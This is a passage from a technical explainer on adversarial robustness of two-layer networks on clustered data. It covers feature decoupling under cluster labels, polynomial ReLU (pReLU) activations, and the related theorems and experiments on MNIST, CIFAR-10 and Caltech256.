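An example x moves each active neuron in group j by a multiple of

(1 − pⱼ)x if x belongs to cluster j, and −pⱼx otherwise.

With tiny initial weights, every pⱼ starts near 1/k. But with binary labels and the logistic loss, every positive example initially pulls all the active positive neurons equally. The table gives the initial weight of each cluster's examples for a neuron that belongs to group 1 or, with binary labels, has a positive output weight. Here k = 10, and clusters 1 to 5 are positive.

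| Examples from | Binary labels | Cluster labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 | +0.5 | +0.9 |
| Clusters 2 to 5 | +0.5 | −0.1 |
| Clusters 6 to 10 | −0.5 | −0.1 |

With cluster labels, the neuron turns towards cluster 1 from the first step and is then active on every training example in that cluster. The other clusters push it away only until it stops responding to them, because a neuron receives no gradient from examples on which it is inactive. Its components along the other cluster centres therefore stay close to zero.

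Li and colleagues proved that the network reaches a state called feature decoupling, in which every neuron in group j is close to a multiple of the centre of cluster j. Reaching this state takes on the order of k⁸/η steps, where η is the step size, and it lasts for a time exponential in roughly √k. During that time, the class prediction is almost perfectly accurate and withstands ℓ2 perturbations of order √d, the best possible order.

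The theorem describes growth rates and guarantees little at realistic sizes. The proof gives a radius of √d/10, while a class-average network's radius is about √(d/k), so the guarantee is better only when there are more than 100 clusters. Like the theorem on feature averaging, this one requires d to be at least of order k¹⁰, which is about 10²⁰ for 100 clusters.

### Why decoupled neurons also need softmax

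Decoupling alone doesn't make a network robust. The zero-bias network in the worked example has one neuron for each input, but its robust radius at d = 100 is only 1.40, because small outputs from many neurons add up.

Softmax weakens this attack because it exponentiates the outputs before adding them, which gives the largest output most of the influence. Suppose each input in the worked example is its own cluster, and the network uses the zero-bias network's weight directions with a softmax. Its radius then depends on λ, the output of each neuron on its own input. (These are direct calculations.)

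| λ | ℓ2 robust radius at d = 100 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 7.1 |

At the precision shown, the last value matches the upper limit for any classifier. For large λ, the network in effect copies the label of the nearest cluster centre. The theorem guarantees that λ reaches at least order log k, which the proof needs to stop many small outputs from adding up.

### A fragile network that fits the cluster labels

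A network can fit cluster labels and still be fragile. Li and colleagues constructed such a network with one neuron per cluster. Each neuron's weight vector is the sum of all the cluster centres in its class, with its own centre counted twice. At the centre of cluster j, neuron j outputs 2d, the other neurons of its class output d, and the neurons of the other class output 0. The network therefore identifies every cluster correctly, and its cross-entropy is exponentially small in d.

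But a perturbation along the sum of a class's centres changes all of that class's neurons together, and one whose size is of order √(d/k) reduces the robust accuracy to almost zero. In the worked example at d = 100, this network has a radius of about 1.9.

The loss alone can't explain why gradient descent finds the robust network rather than the fragile constructed one, since scaling up either network brings its loss as close to zero as desired. The explanation is gradient descent's implicit bias. When training starts from small weights, clusters of the same class push a neuron away, so the neuron never acquires the shared component that makes the constructed network fragile.

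With cluster labels, a preference for small weights also favours the robust network. For the same gap between the correct output and the next largest, the fragile network's weight vectors must be √(k/2 + 3) times as long as the robust network's, or about seven times as long for k = 100. The fragile network shares neurons between clusters, which makes its weights larger here but keeps them small when the labels are binary.

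### Experiments with finer labels

Li and colleagues repeated their synthetic experiment, with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions, using cluster labels. Each group of neurons aligned almost exclusively with its own cluster's centre. The same happened when they trained a small classifier with all ten CIFAR-10 labels, both on features from an image network and on features from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions.

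To measure robustness, they trained 18-layer residual networks from scratch on two binary tasks, telling even MNIST digits from odd ones and separating the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the last five. For each task, they compared a network trained on the two labels with one trained on all ten. Under PGD attacks in both ℓ2 and ℓ∞, the network trained on ten labels kept higher robust accuracy as the perturbations grew.

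They found the same on the synthetic data, where they also tried adversarial training. It worked best with perturbations of length 40, close to the longest any classifier can withstand (about 39). The resulting network had partly decoupled neurons and was slightly less robust than the one trained on cluster labels.

In these tests, Li and colleagues predicted the class by adding the five outputs for one class and subtracting the other five, without a softmax, which differs from the theorem's rule. At the cluster centres of the synthetic data, a perfectly decoupled network has a radius of 22.6 under this rule, compared with 17.5 for a class-average network. With a softmax and large outputs, the decoupled network's radius would be close to 39, so the synthetic experiment probably understates what decoupling can achieve.

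The gain on CIFAR-10 came from training on ten labels instead of two, but ordinary CIFAR-10 networks already train on all ten and are still fragile. Improving on them this way would require labels finer than the usual ten.

### How fine the labels have to be

In the worked example at d = 100, each class contains 50 patterns. Suppose each label covers g patterns from one class, the neurons for that label learn the average of those patterns, and the outputs are large enough that the largest one determines the class. The robust radius is then √(d/(2g)).

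| Labels in total | Patterns per label | ℓ2 robust radius |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 5 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 2 | 5 |
| 100 | 1 | 7.1 |

Partial refinement helps, but doubling the radius takes four times as many labels. The labels also have to match the real patterns. If they split every cluster at random, examples with different labels look alike, so training doesn't move their neurons towards different clusters.

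For photographs, finer labels can mark the parts of an object, such as a car's wheels and doors. Chawin Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) trained models that first mark out the parts in an image and then pass them to a tiny classifier that names the object. Li and colleagues cite this work as evidence that detailed annotation can improve robustness without more images. However, their theorem doesn't cover part labels, because it is about cluster labels, which describe the whole input rather than a region of it.

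*PartImageNet++ Dataset* (2026) points out that Sitawarin and colleagues' model and a similar one, ROCK, were tested only on small datasets suited to parts, because few images have part annotations. Both models also need many extra parameters. ROCK's measured robustness may be too high because one of its steps isn't differentiable.

### A polynomial version of ReLU

In 2024, Min and Vidal kept the binary labels and changed the activation function. Their network, which they call a pReLU network, computes

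N(x) = v₁σ(w₁·x)^p / ‖w₁‖^(p−1) + … + vₕσ(wₕ·x)^p / ‖wₕ‖^(p−1),

where σ is ReLU and h is the number of neurons. With p = 1 this is an ordinary two-layer ReLU network without biases. The division keeps the degree of homogeneity at 2 for every p.

For an input of length 1, each neuron's response is the ReLU response multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the input and the weight vector, raised to the power p − 1. At 60 degrees the cosine is ½, so with p = 3 the neuron responds a quarter as strongly as a ReLU neuron.

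Cubing each neuron's output makes an attack that spreads small changes over many neurons much less effective. In the zero-bias network, raising fifty coordinates from 0 to 0.1 increases their sum by 5, but the sum of their cubes by only 0.05. At d = 100, cubing raises the network's robust radius from 1.40 to 7.1, the upper limit. The attacker then does best to concentrate on a single neuron of the other class.

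Min and Vidal studied K clusters with orthogonal centres of length 1. They proved that a network with one pReLU neuron per cluster and p > 2 withstands perturbations of size up to almost √2/2 if the clusters are tight or the dimension is high. By comparison, the class-average network has a radius of about 1/√K (see the table).

| Clusters | Class-average ReLU network | One pReLU neuron per cluster |
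|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.71 |

### Which way a neuron turns

The activation function also affects which of these networks gradient descent finds. While the weights are tiny, every example's loss has nearly the same slope. A neuron with a positive output weight then turns towards

y₁cos^(p−1)(μ₁, w) μ₁ + … + y_K cos^(p−1)(μ_K, w) μ_K,

where μₖ is a cluster centre, yₖ is its label, and the sum includes only clusters on which the neuron is active. With ReLU, all these clusters pull or push equally hard. With a larger p, those closest in angle to the neuron have more influence.

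Suppose a neuron's cosines with two positive centres are 0.5 and 0.4, a ratio of 1.25. The neuron turns towards the first centre if the ratio between the two pulls is greater than 1.25, and towards the average if it is smaller.

| p | Ratio of the pulls | Effect on the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ReLU) | 1 | turns towards the average |
| 2 | 1.25 | keeps the same ratio |
| 3 | 1.56 | turns towards the first centre |
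| 4 | 1.95 | turns towards the first centre, more strongly |

With p = 3, a neuron aligns more and more with its nearest centre relative to the others, until it points almost directly at that centre. Different neurons start nearest to different centres, so they end up pointing in different directions even without cluster labels.

### What is proved about pReLU

Min and Vidal's 2024 proof about training covers only the early phase, on a dataset with one example exactly at each cluster centre. They showed that a ReLU neuron close to its class average stays close to it. With p of at least 3, a pReLU neuron that starts outside a small region around the average can't enter that region, and a pReLU neuron close to a cluster centre of its own class stays close to that centre. They conjectured that a pReLU network trained on noisy clusters ends up close to the network with one neuron per cluster.

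In 2025, Min and Vidal proved the pReLU conjecture for gradient flow and every p > 2, with high probability over the training data. If the noise in each cluster has a typical length of α, the trained network withstands perturbations up to √2/2 minus a term of order α^(2/p). Ignoring constant factors, this term is about 0.22 for α = 0.1 and p = 3.

They also proved that no classifier can be robust beyond a perturbation size of √2/2. At that size, an attacker can raise the error rate to at least the smaller class's share of the clusters, which is 40% with 12 positive and 8 negative clusters. The most accurate classifier on unperturbed data essentially copies the label of the nearest cluster centre. It is also nearly the most robust, so accuracy and robustness don't conflict here.

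The proof requires initial weights with a scale of about α^(8K), which is 10⁻⁸⁰ for ten clusters and α = 0.1. Each cluster must also have at least one neuron that has an output weight of the right sign and starts clearly closer to that cluster than to the others in its class. Random weights in high dimensions don't meet this second condition, because they are almost perpendicular to every cluster centre.

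In an experiment with ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions, Min and Vidal found that gradient descent from small random weights still reached the predicted network, though the neurons took longer to align than when they started slightly closer to the centres. The theorem also assumes the square loss and an equal number of examples from each cluster. Only the analysis of the early phase carries over to the logistic and exponential losses.

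### Limits on the choice of p

A larger p biases neurons more strongly towards the nearest centre, but it also slows the start of training. In 1,000 dimensions, a random weight vector typically has a cosine of about 0.03 with any given centre. The pull from that centre is about 1/330 of its ReLU value with p = 3 and about 1/7,900 with p = 4. The response also scales with ‖x‖^p, so it can vanish or explode unless the inputs have length close to 1. Min and Vidal therefore normalised their images before training.

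A second limit comes from correlated clusters. *Learning Gaussian Multi-Index Models with Gradient Flow* (Simsek et al., 2025) studies networks learning k hidden directions in a related regression problem. When the inner product between directions exceeds c/(c + k) for some constant c, the average of the directions changes from a saddle point, which training can leave, into a minimum.

A direct calculation with the pReLU formula gives a threshold of the same form. Suppose a neuron is active on all m clusters of its own class and on no others, and each pair of their centres has an inner product of β. The class average attracts the neuron whenever β exceeds

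(p − 2) / (m + p − 2).

With p = 3, this threshold is 0.17 for five clusters per class and 0.02 for fifty. With p = 4 and five clusters, it is 0.29. Raising p therefore helps with correlated clusters but slows training. With many clusters, even slight correlation can bring back feature averaging.

### Experiments with pReLU

Min and Vidal first trained networks of 2,000 neurons on data from ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions, with initial weights of about 10⁻⁷. The ReLU network's dominant neurons pointed along the two class averages, while the dominant neurons of the pReLU network (p = 3) pointed along the ten cluster centres. The pReLU network was much more robust under PGD attacks. With 20 clusters, the ReLU network became more fragile, but the pReLU network remained robust.

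Min and Vidal trained networks of 500 neurons to tell even from odd MNIST digits, using Adam and initial weights of ordinary size. Robust accuracy under one of AutoAttack's PGD variants rose with p, and clean accuracy was slightly higher than with ReLU. But the neurons did not learn individual digits, so the theory's explanation doesn't apply directly. The hidden layer's responses varied in more directions than with ReLU, and Min and Vidal conjecture that this explains the gain.

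They also trained the networks to recognise all ten digits, a task with no hidden subclasses in its labels. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| Perturbation | ReLU | p = 2 | p = 3 | p = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1 | 98.2 | 98.2 | 98.0 |
| ℓ∞, 0.05 | 51.2 | 84.4 | 89.2 | 91.3 |
| ℓ∞, 0.1 | 4.0 | 34.6 | 52.2 | 63.7 |
| ℓ2, 1 | 30.1 | 64.0 | 72.6 | 77.5 |
| ℓ2, 2 | 0.7 | 10.1 | 16.5 | 23.9 |
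| ℓ1, 10 | 9.8 | 29.4 | 35.4 | 40.2 |

The robustness gains are large and appear in all three norms, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. However, the largest ℓ∞ perturbation tested is 0.1, a third of the usual size for MNIST. Polynomial activations also shrink many gradients, so a gradient-free attack would be a useful check for gradient masking.

The results for p = 2 suggest that something other than neuron alignment contributes to the gain. For ℓ∞ perturbations of size 0.05, raising p from 1 to 2 gains 33 points and raising it from 1 to 4 gains 40, although at p = 2 a neuron has no tendency to turn towards the nearest centre. On MNIST, the shape of the activation function may matter more than its effect on which features the neurons learn.

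The third dataset, Caltech256, contains images in 256 object categories. Min and Vidal divided the categories into ten arbitrary groups and trained pReLU networks to predict the group from the features of a fixed 152-layer network trained on ImageNet. Accuracy and robustness both improved as p increased. The features formed clusters, as the theory assumes. However, only the final classifier used pReLU, and a robust classifier can't make the whole system robust if the feature extractor is highly sensitive to its input.

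In *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) base robustness certificates on the same cluster structure in pre-trained features.

### Model, objective and optimiser

Cluster labels change the objective by adding information that the binary labels lack. The pReLU result doesn't require this information and keeps the same objective and gradient flow, but it changes the model. Unlike a ReLU network, a pReLU network with p > 1 is not piecewise linear in its input, so training searches a different set of functions. The result therefore doesn't show whether another loss or optimiser can lead a ReLU network to a robust solution on the same data.

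Changing the set of functions a network can represent isn't enough by itself to make it robust. In an experiment with 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions, Min and Vidal found that a two-layer ReLU network, a four-layer ReLU network and a tanh network all ended up fragile. Only a pReLU network came close to the best possible robustness.

They then removed the division by ‖w‖^(p−1) from a pReLU network with p = 3. The new network can represent the same functions, because its output weights can absorb the missing factor, but it became fragile when trained with SGD from small random weights. The pReLU network also became fragile when its initial weights had a standard deviation of 0.5. It therefore needed small initial weights to become robust, whereas Li and colleagues found in their synthetic experiments that ReLU networks needed them for feature averaging, which has the opposite effect.

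For polynomial networks, changing only the optimiser can be enough to reach a robust solution. Gradient flow on the pReLU parameters is mathematically the same as a modified gradient flow on the network without the division that rescales the gradient according to the current weights. The 2025 guarantee therefore applies to the modified flow, whereas plain SGD failed on the same network in the experiment. The argument doesn't extend to ReLU networks, because at p = 1 the factor ‖w‖^(p−1) equals 1 and the two methods are identical.
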